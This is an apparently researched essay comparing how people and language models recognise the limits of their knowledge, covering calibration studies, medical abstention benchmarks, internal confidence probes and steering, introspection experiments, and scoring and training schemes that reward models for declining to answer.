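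*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor themselves, cites this work as evidence that models struggle to adjust their confidence after a task, a limitation "not observed in humans". But in the trivia results, both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after the quiz than before it, and people did not.

Accuracy also affects scores for resolution, which is how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists can correct for this with the M-ratio, which divides a measure of resolution by a measure of skill at the task. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all the information that went into the answers. Liu and colleagues report that language models' scores on such measures are generally weak to moderate. They also report mixed findings on whether models recognize the limits of their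 knowledge, with people often doing better, and warn that some comparisons rest on fewer than 50 examples.

The participants in Cash and colleagues' study were not experts, and no task compared their own subjects with unfamiliar ones. A hundred runs of one chatbot are less varied than a hundred people. The results still undermine any blanket claim that people can tell when they are wrong and machines cannot.

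### Questions without an answer

An unanswerable question is a purer test of whether people notice, because any answer is an error. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 83 people judged whether questions could be answered. The 24 questions covered mathematics and common sense and came from collections that researchers also use to test language models.

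People recognized unanswerable questions more often than chance, with a 96% probability that the effect was real. But they were better at recognizing answerable questions, mainly because of their responses to the mathematics questions. Adults apparently tend to assume that a mathematics problem has an answer, even when their task is to check whether it has one. The schoolchildren who calculated a ship's captain's age from the number of his sheep and goats made an extreme version of the same mistake.

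*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a medical test in which some multiple-choice questions concern invented conditions, some are malformed, and others have had their correct option removed. All twelve language models tested did poorly at recognizing gaps in their knowledge and answered confidently even when none of the options was right.

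*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on 1,373 of these questions. The smaller and older model, gpt-4.1-nano, recognized 19% of the questions with a missing answer and 26% of the unanswerable ones, while gpt-5.5 recognized 68% and 56%. gpt-5.5 was also more accurate (85% against 56%), and its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (0.82 against 0.58 on the scale in Cash and colleagues' table). But its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high.

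The newer model makes fewer errors and detects more of the traps. A hospital that switched to it and saw less harm could not tell from the harm alone which improvement had helped more. These scores also can't show whether doctors would do better, because only the models took the test. A doctor who has learned that every exam question has one correct option might well pick a wrong option when none is correct.

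### Physicians and models mark the same answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to 3,800 medical questions as correct or incorrect. They could abstain to indicate that they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently. The table shows how well some of the markers agreed with the physicians' majority verdict and how often they abstained. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

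| | Agreement (kappa) | Abstained on easiest questions | Abstained on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. Gemini 3 Flash marked all 19,000 answers without abstaining, and agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well as a typical physician did. The two models that abstained most were the least accurate. One of them abstained slightly less on hard questions than on easy ones, so its abstentions don't help identify which questions are difficult.

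Of these comparisons, this one best matches the popular claim, because professionals said "I lack the expertise" more often as questions in their own subject got harder. But the same physicians had rated how hard the questions were, so a physician who felt lost would tend both to abstain and to call the question hard. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether the physicians abstained on answers they would have marked wrongly. The physicians also differed widely in how readily they admitted that they could not judge. On the hardest questions, the middle half of them abstained at rates from 7% to 41%. The agreement scores leave out abstentions, which helps anyone who declines the difficult cases.

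The models were mostly small and ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The wording of a test also affects how often models abstain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that medical models abstained more safely when given an explicit option to do so, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. People respond to such options too, as the Cincinnati survey about an imaginary law showed. However, Philipp and colleagues offered the option, and seven of their nine models hardly used it.

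Radiologists outscored all 16 AI models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, in a test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The test used 200 cases and let the models answer "I don't know". The radiologists scored 989 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model scored 758. Because the score combines accuracy with confidence, the radiologists may have won by reading the images better, by judging their own readings better, or both. The result therefore doesn't show whether human failure is milder because people make fewer errors or because they notice more of them.

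### How much noticing can achieve

Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment with students in Haifa gives a rough estimate of how much people reduce their errors by noticing when they are likely to be wrong. The students got about 53% of the questions wrong when they had to answer them all. When they could skip questions and a mistake cost one shekel, they answered about half and got about 12% of the full set wrong.

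Skipping therefore removed roughly three-quarters of the errors (41 of every 53), but also about a fifth of the right answers (9 of every 47). If the students had skipped half the questions at random, they would have lost half of their errors and half of their right answers. Errors stayed low here mostly because the students both noticed when they were likely to be wrong and acted on it, so there is some truth in the popular explanation.

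It helped far less on the misleading questions, where most of the answers students chose to give were wrong. Noticing therefore makes human failure much milder when wrong answers feel doubtful, but barely milder when they feel right. Experts' wrong answers may often feel right, since Han and Dunning found that experts were at least as confident in their mistakes as other people were.

### Knowledge to fall back on

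General knowledge is the best supported of the other explanations. The viewers of distorted photographs did better even though they couldn't decline to answer, and the historians who read documents from outside their period still did better than students. In both cases people lost less accuracy, so they had fewer errors to notice.

Breadth of knowledge no longer favours people as clearly as it did in the 1980s. MYCIN had no concept of death, but a language model has been trained on text about death, electronics and cholera. On Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, Claude Sonnet got 16.2 of 22 right, compared with 11.5 for people. If broad knowledge makes failure milder, a model that knows more than an ordinary person about a neighbouring subject might fail more mildly there, even without noticing that it has left its area of competence.

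Broad competence in one medium may not help in another, though. Gemini scored far below people on the sketches, although it could discuss the objects in them. Someone who had seen it answer written questions about owls would have had little warning that it could not recognize a drawing of one.

### Speed, choice of work and colleagues

People may also do less damage because they work slowly. Suppose a doctor and a program both use a wrong dose that takes two days to show its effects, and neither detects the error until then. If the doctor treats 10 patients a day and the program treats 1,000, the doctor gives the wrong dose to 20 patients and the program gives it to 2,000, even though their error rates and ability to notice errors are the same. None of the comparisons above let people or models see the results of their answers and adjust, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the difference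 in real work comes from speed.

Experts may also avoid unfamiliar work. Imagine that a surgeon and a program each face 20 unusual cases. A clinic rule sends 15 of the surgeon's cases elsewhere, and she gets 2 of the remaining 5 wrong. The program receives all 20 and gets 4 wrong. The surgeon errs on 40% of the unusual cases she treats and the program on 20%, but her failure seems milder because she makes fewer errors in total. Experiments remove this difference in caseload when researchers choose the questions and everyone must answer, so they show little about how much professionals gain from turning cases away, whether by their own judgment or under a referral rule.

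Colleagues and institutions can catch errors that the person who made them never suspected. Even McCarthy's cholera example had such a safeguard, because MYCIN's advice went to a physician rather than directly to the patient. A fair comparison between a doctor and a program would give both the same reviewers, rather than having a pharmacist, a nurse and a second reader check the doctor's work while the program's output goes straight to a user.

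Reviewers help most when they make different mistakes from the person they are checking. In Cash and colleagues' sketching game, people and ChatGPT found the same drawings hard (their success rates correlated at 0.87), so either would often have missed the other's errors. On the trivia, there was no reliable correlation between people and any chatbot, which would make a person a more useful check. Most pairs of chatbots did correlate with each other, at 0.41 to 0.82.

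A model's rating of its own work is especially unreliable. Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five models that marked their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. People have related weaknesses. The pathologists in Elmore's study shifted towards a colleague's first diagnosis when they knew it.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give experts and models the same cases from inside and outside the experts' field and add one safeguard at a time. Everyone would first have to answer immediately, then be allowed to decline, then get more time and early results, and finally have a reviewer who had not seen the first answer. The change in errors after each addition would show how much that safeguard contributed. Existing comparisons mostly cover the first two stages, usually with non-experts.

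### Where people fail abruptly

As questions get harder, accuracy can fall sharply for people and gradually for machines. The American internists who diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly got only 6% of the harder ones right, though all the cases were within general medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models whose answers physicians marked in Philipp and colleagues' study, was right on 76% of the easiest questions and 47% of the hardest. The two studies used different questions and definitions of difficulty, so they cannot show whose accuracy falls faster.

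The kind of change seems to matter more. The network trained to cope with one sort of visual noise failed when the pictures looked slightly different but still showed the same objects. People barely notice such changes, but they tend to fail suddenly when a problem looks the same and needs a different answer, as when Reder and Ritter switched the operator in a familiar sum or when a healthy cheek pulled a patient's mouth to one side.

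General knowledge offers little protection when it supplies the wrong answer. Failing slowly helps only if the person sees some sign of the error in time to correct it. A doctor may have days to see that a treatment is not working, but a pilot without an instrument rating who has flown into cloud may have only minutes. He usually has nobody with him to catch the mistake, and he may notice it too late to turn back.

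## Whether language models register that they do not know

Some researchers deny that language models can notice their own ignorance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) claims that the models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they cannot monitor and control their own thinking.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their argument on how the models produce text. A model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next, picks one, and repeats the process. They argue that this process distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as another likely phrase, not a report of doubt. They add that people can refrain from judging, whereas models must always produce an output.

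This last contrast is weak, because the output can be "I don't know". The rest of the argument is more serious. It is based on the models' design rather than new experiments, but parts of it can be tested. A doctor may feel doubt, tell the patient, and call a specialist because of it. Similarly, a model might have a signal that tracks its errors, report that signal to the user, or use it in deciding whether to answer. It could do one of these without the others. If the denial is right, the model should have no such signal to report or use.

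### Possible signals

The most direct candidate is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. In a multiple-choice question the answer can be a single token, such as "2", so researchers can read one number for each option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Its raw probabilities were far too extreme, so they softened them with a standard formula:

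pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for option i, and a larger τ brings the probabilities closer together. A τ of 4.1 gave the best calibration on 1,000 questions set aside for choosing τ. If the model gave one option 99% and split the remaining 1% equally among three others, the formula would cut that 99% to 57%.

This correction makes the stated confidence more realistic but does not help to separate right answers from wrong ones, which GPT-4o's probabilities already did well. They scored 0.90 on the scale that Cash and colleagues used to compare people with chatbots, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model with no information about its own reliability could not have produced this result. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues from 2022, had reached a similar conclusion.

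Answer probability is harder to use for longer answers. A model may give a fact a high probability overall but divide it among twenty phrasings, so that each has a low probability. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If ten answers name seven different cities, rather than the same city nine times, the model is probably guessing.

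Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree does not catch a mistake the model has learned. A model that had wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would say so ten times out of ten. Liu and colleagues cite research that found false statements made with high certainty across several models and tasks. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had the same trouble with misleading questions, and asking them again would probably not have helped either.

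Researchers can also look for a signal in the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer of the network computes. They fit a simple formula, called a probe, to predict something about the answer from those numbers. Kumaran and colleagues fitted probes to the activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variation in the model's answer probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. But they scored only 0.59 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the answer probabilities themselves scored 0.62. Gemma therefore had a clear internal signal of confidence, but it was only slightly related to whether the answer was right.

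### Familiar names

Researchers at Anthropic have described a mechanism that could produce confident errors. A circuit (a set of connected components inside the network) appears to detect whether the person or thing named in a question is familiar to the model. If so, the circuit can suppress the response "I don't know". It seems to run separately from the retrieval of facts, so it could suppress that response even when the model lacks the facts to answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts the discovery of such circuits among the first attempts to find the mechanisms behind models' self-knowledge.

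Suppose a user asks a model for the title of a famous physicist's school-leaving essay, and the model's training data contains the physicist's name thousands of times but never the title. If recognizing the name is enough to suppress "I don't know", the model will produce a plausible title. If the user asks about an invented physicist, nothing suppresses "I don't know", and the model declines to answer. Such a model would do well on a test with invented names and badly on obscure questions about real people. Similarly, the experts in Atir and Dunning's research and in Han and Dunning's were fairly good at rejecting invented terms but poor at doubting their own wrong answers.

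This closely resembles people's quick feeling of knowing, except that people who find a question familiar then search their memory and may still conclude that they don't know. A model could have a similar second chance, because its probabilities may be spread thinly over many possible titles. That would protect the user only if the spread affected what the model did next.

One result from Gemma suggests that a familiar name is not always the main source of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also fitted probes to the model's activity after it had read the question but before it saw the four possible answers, and found almost no sign of its later confidence. This is weak evidence against the Anthropic account, because confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends heavily on the alternatives. One question in the study, about who won an engineering award, offered "Golden Gate" as an option.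 Names may matter more when the model has to supply the answer.

### Changing a model's confidence

In their main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models' confidence guides their decisions to answer or decline. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose one of the four, which provided a measure of their confidence. They were then given the same questions with a fifth option, which let them decline when no answer seemed clearly correct.

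GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it declined, with a standardized effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easy it was to find relevant information online. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

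That looks like the behaviour of the students in Haifa, who answered when their confidence passed a threshold. But the benefit was much smaller:

| | Haifa students (error cost 1) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right when they had to answer | 47% | 64% |
| Questions answered when they could decline | 50% | 43% |
| Right among the answers given | 76% | 69% |
| Errors avoided by declining | 77% | 63% |
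| Right answers lost by declining | 19% | 53% |

GPT-4o's choices about which questions to decline were only a little better than chance. Declining 57% of the questions at random would have avoided 57% of its errors and lost 57% of its right answers. Its confidence was a good signal of whether it would be right. Given a score of 0.90, if it had answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident, more than 80% of those answers should have been right. Its confidence did influence which questions it declined, but too weakly to help much.

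The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The students had to recall their answers and earned money for correct ones, while GPT-4o was warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option, so the warning could have led the model to decline some questions it would otherwise have got right.

A correlation between confidence and declining could also have a common cause, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside Gemma. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to the option of declining, and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets did not differ in accuracy. The difference between its average internal activity on the two sets gave them a pattern, v, which they added to the model's activity, r, while it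 processed 500 other questions:

new r = r + α × v

Kumaran and colleagues scaled v to 3% of the usual size of the activity and varied α from −2 to 2. With no intervention, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. They estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the real answers and the option of declining, and 26% from a change in how the model acted at a given level of confidence.

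This is good evidence that activity inside the model controls whether it declines, but it is less certain that this activity is a sense of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two sets of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the pattern they extracted may simply make declining more or less likely without representing confidence. The estimate of 67% has a similar weakness, because a model that picks its most probable option will decline whenever declining is that option. A cleaner test would extract the pattern from questions that offered no way to decline, then check whether it still changed how often the model declined. Kumaran and colleagues decided against this because they wanted the pattern to come from the setting in which the model would use it.

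The push also made little difference to accuracy. Between the two extremes, the share of questions that Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of those answers fell only from 59% to 54%. If Gemma had mainly declined questions it would get wrong, accuracy should have dropped much further. This fits the finding that Gemma's confidence was barely related to whether it was right.

In a final experiment, the models received an explicit threshold, such as 70%, and an instruction to decline whenever they were less confident than that. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

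T = 1.8 × C − 97.6

where C is its confidence as a percentage. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T equal to C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o already declined half the time when the threshold was only 46%.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. Gemma almost never declined to answer under the original wording until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the earlier experiment. Confidence can evidently guide whether a model answers, but users may see little sign of this if they word the instruction poorly.

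All of these results come from models that answered with one token and could not reason first. A model that writes several pages can check a step, go back or change its method, so low confidence could affect its behaviour at many points. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same kind of confidence controls those decisions, and the models they tested are much weaker than the strongest now in use.

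### Stating how sure it is

A user usually sees none of these internal signals and has to rely on the text of the answer. Liu and colleagues report that answers from leading models mostly fail to convey the uncertainty that other measures reveal. A model may give five different dates for a treaty in ten attempts, each worded as fact.

Numerical confidence ratings are not much better than verbal ones. When researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the responses fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings. Liu and colleagues also compare M-ratios, for which 1 is the benchmark. The ratios were about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and about 0.85 to 1.05 for answer probabilities, though the two ranges come from different models.

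A model's stated confidence still carries information, contrary to the view that models have no metacognition. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than answer probabilities at picking out errors, and the two measures correlated only loosely, at 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. Stated confidence therefore reflects something that also affects a model's behaviour, although it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

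This ability may be improving. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at describing how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision. Explaining a decision differs from judging whether an answer is correct, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models share every weakness of GPT-4o.

### Forecasting success on longer tasks

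Like a person taking on a week's work, a model given a long task has to judge beforehand whether it can finish, and a small error in its confidence about each step can produce a large error in that judgment. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one correctly 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model estimated its accuracy at 99% per step, it would put that chance at 82%. An error of only four percentage points per step would therefore lead it to accept many tasks that it should hand over.

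According to Liu and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. The predictions did not improve as the models became more familiar with the tasks, and models trained to reason at length predicted no better than others. Liu and colleagues add that overconfidence led models to make poor decisions when they worked as agents, carrying out a series of actions towards a goal.

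Other research found that models had particular trouble predicting difficulty on hard questions and on questions unlike those they had learned from. This is the most troubling finding about whether models can detect the limits of their competence, because those questions lie beyond the limits. In some cases the model had useful information about a task's difficulty but did not change its approach. Models were also poor at dividing limited effort among several problems and at deciding when to give up on one and move to the next.

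Longer reasoning can make self-assessment worse. In experiments with digit manipulation, long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but less able to tell which of their answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 could not keep track of the length of its own reasoning, although researchers found reliable information about progress inside smaller models trained on its outputs. This again suggests that a model can have information it cannot report, though here the evidence comes from different models.

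Simpler tasks have produced more encouraging results. The AI researcher Christopher Ackerman built a game in which models could do well only by using information about their own knowledge, so he did not have to rely on their self-reports. According to Liu and colleagues, some models used their confidence effectively on factual and reasoning questions. As with people, success on short questions does not show that the same judgment will work for a long project.

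### The knowledge-boundary test in AwarenessBench

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, on 15 abilities that they group under the heading of awareness. One of the tests concerns the boundary of a model's knowledge. It uses 453 very hard questions, of which 198 come from a set of graduate-level science problems and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written to defeat the best models. The model answers each question. In a separate conversation, it sees the question again and says whether it can answer correctly. Its score is

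(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all questions

The separate conversation is sensible because it keeps the model from defending an answer it has just given. But the score is difficult to interpret. Li and colleagues give 20.2% as the result of random behaviour, but choosing "yes" or "no" by coin toss would match the outcome half the time, however many answers were right. A model that got 30% of the questions right could score 70% by always saying "no". Scores above 20.2% are therefore not evidence of self-knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model overall, was the only one to exceed 50% on every ability in the benchmark, including this one.

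A high score could also come from telling the two sources apart. Suppose a model gets 80% of the science problems and 10% of the exam questions right. If it outputs "yes" for every science problem and "no" for every exam question, it scores between 80% and 90%, depending on the mix, even if it cannot tell which answers within each set are wrong. This ability would still be useful, just as it is useful for a surgeon to know that tax law is not her subject, but it would not help the model find its mistakes on the science problems.

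The large human lead on the benchmark could come at least partly from how the human score was calculated. Li and colleagues tested 36 people in three groups (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students), and even the weakest group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. But people answered only 15 questions from the knowledge-boundary test, and their score included a fixed 100% for recognizing their own writing, because everyone in a small pilot had done this perfectly. If people and a model both scored 50% on the knowledge boundary, and the model also scored 50% (chance) on recognizing its own writing, people would average 75% and the model 50%. People would then have a relative lead of 50% despite being no better at knowing what they did not know.

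People also led on metacognition, by 18.1%. Part of that score came from a questionnaire that included a statement about recognizing and accepting one's limitations, and those who rated themselves more highly scored better. The overclaiming experiments give good reason to distrust such a measure, since a person or model that overestimates its self-knowledge would score higher.

### Whether this is introspection

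Researchers who accept that models have useful confidence signals still disagree about whether the models introspect. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which rules out a model that infers its state from its own earlier text. The model must also represent that it is in the state, and not merely express the state in words.

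The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking it what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the next word is "love". The report is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model had not recognized anything about itself before it produced the word.

The same objection applies to the experiments on declining, and it is the best reason to doubt that they show introspection. Kumaran and colleagues offered "decline" as a fifth option beside four possible answers. The model may choose "decline" simply because the question gives little support to any of the four. It would then decline at suitable moments without representing its own ignorance.

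Kumaran and colleagues reply that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it declines to answer, even after accounting for answer probability, which suggests some further self-evaluation. But the model stated its confidence after seeing the question and its earlier answer, so it could have judged that answer as it would judge another model's. A stricter test would ask another model to rate the same answers. If those ratings predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the first model had special access to itself. The existing controls for difficulty and topic only partly rule this out. Kumaran and colleagues also found no sign that Gemma had privileged access to whether it was right, beyond its two measures of confidence.

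Lindsey tried to meet the objection by asking a model about something it could not read from its own text. He recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in Claude, then injected this pattern while asking the model whether it noticed any unusual thoughts. To answer yes, the model had to report noticing something unusual, not just mention the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. In some successful cases, they reported an unusual thought before writing anything that could have revealed it.

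This is stronger evidence of introspection than a well-chosen "I don't know", but noticing a foreign pattern is a different ability from noticing that a fact is missing. Lindsey also writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm", that injection puts the model in an unnatural situation, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialized. He did not directly demonstrate the kind of internal representation his fourth condition requires. Claude also added details about its supposed experience, such as how intense the thought felt, which Lindsey could not verify and Claude may have made up. Liu and colleagues cite another study, by Song and colleagues, that reached a negative conclusion about whether models can introspect on their knowledge of language.

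Doubts about introspection separate models from people less cleanly than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. If Koriat is right, people infer what they know from what comes to mind rather than inspecting their memory directly. Some of these judgments might not meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection, though they are still useful.

The origin of the signal matters to users mainly when the questions change. A model that has learned which kinds of question tend to be hard may sensibly decline to answer those, but answer confidently when a new kind of question resembles an easy one. A signal that comes from failing to retrieve a fact might remain more reliable on new kinds of question. To tell the two apart, researchers could write pairs of questions that have nearly the same wording but where the model knows only one of the answers, and check whether its confidence is lower on the other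 question.

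## Training models to abstain and ask for help

A language model may have a useful signal of its own errors and still answer every question, because its training never rewarded it for declining. If developers reward declining, the model may learn to recognize the limits of its competence, or it may merely output "I don't know" more often.

### What a guess is worth

Most tests give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs c points, and an answer has a probability p of being right, answering pays on average when

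p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

This is the formula for the students in Haifa, with the gain from a right answer set at 1. When c is 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on each of another 30 and 20% on each of the last 30, and it can distinguish the three groups.

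| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| When at least 60% sure | 54 | 16 | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| When at least 90% sure | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

Each policy ranks first under one of the three rules. A developer who compares models by accuracy alone will choose the one that makes 40 mistakes over the one that makes 4.

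### The case against accuracy scores

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have been making this choice for years. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that an "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

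Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but the safeguard also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

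These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the models' behaviour it explains. GPT-5-mini learned to decline even though accuracy was already the usual measure. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace some false answers to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They expect a pretrained model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even when the text contains no errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise treats scoring as amplifying errors that computational limits and flawed data would cause anyway. Human raters may add to the problem because, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, they tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

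The same paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch with the correct output, and "I don't know" would apparently count as one. A model that declined every question would state no falsehoods, but nobody would use it, so the practical question is how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid each wrong one.

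### Stating the rule in the question

Without a stated penalty, a model has to use its own threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a penalty of about 0.6 points. The right threshold depends on the question, since a false answer about a drug dose does more harm than one about a film.

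Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess in a quiz but decline to answer when errors are heavily penalized. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

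Moon ran a closer test on 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models decline less often, when it should have made them decline more often. The rate fell by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 percentage points without it. Without the line, the least consistent version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one.

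The models might have misjudged their chances of being right, so Moon gave them a candidate answer with the probability that it was correct and asked whether to submit it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Control therefore failed even when the models didn't have to do the monitoring themselves. Larger models may do better, and the four leading ones did respond to the threshold. Still, a high rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model decides whether to answer based on its chances of being right.

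### Fine-tuning on questions the model fails

In the simplest training method, developers give the model questions with known answers, keep its right answers as examples, and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then continue training the model on these examples, which is called fine-tuning. Moon cites three research groups that used fine-tuning in 2024 to teach models to decline questions beyond their knowledge.

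This method can cause over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. One reason is faulty marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that automatic marking can reject a valid answer because the list of accepted answers omits it. If the list contains only "the Netherlands" and the model answers "Holland", fine-tuning will teach it to decline a question it got right. The model may also learn what the declined questions look like and decline similar ones even when it knows the answers.

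Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, measured a drawback of a related approach. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 23,000 unanswerable problems, each with reasoning that ended in declining to answer, and about 57,000 answerable ones. They then trained it further on mathematics. The model became good at declining unanswerable questions, but it got only 77% of the answerable ones right, compared with 85% for a model trained by their own method. When the prompt invited the models to abstain, the figures were 68% and 84%.

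### Rewards for declining and for stated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty for wrong answers. With both methods, each model suits only one level of risk.

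RLCR, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, avoids this by training a model to state its confidence along with its answer. If s is the stated confidence, the reward is

1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer, and −s² for a wrong one

When the real chance of being right is q and the model states confidence s, the average reward is 2qs − s², which is highest when s equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 30% or 90%. The user or another program can then apply any threshold to the stated confidence. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that this reward is equivalent to scoring the answer at every possible threshold and adding up the results. They also found that the RLCR model they tested stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, which is a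 practical drawback.

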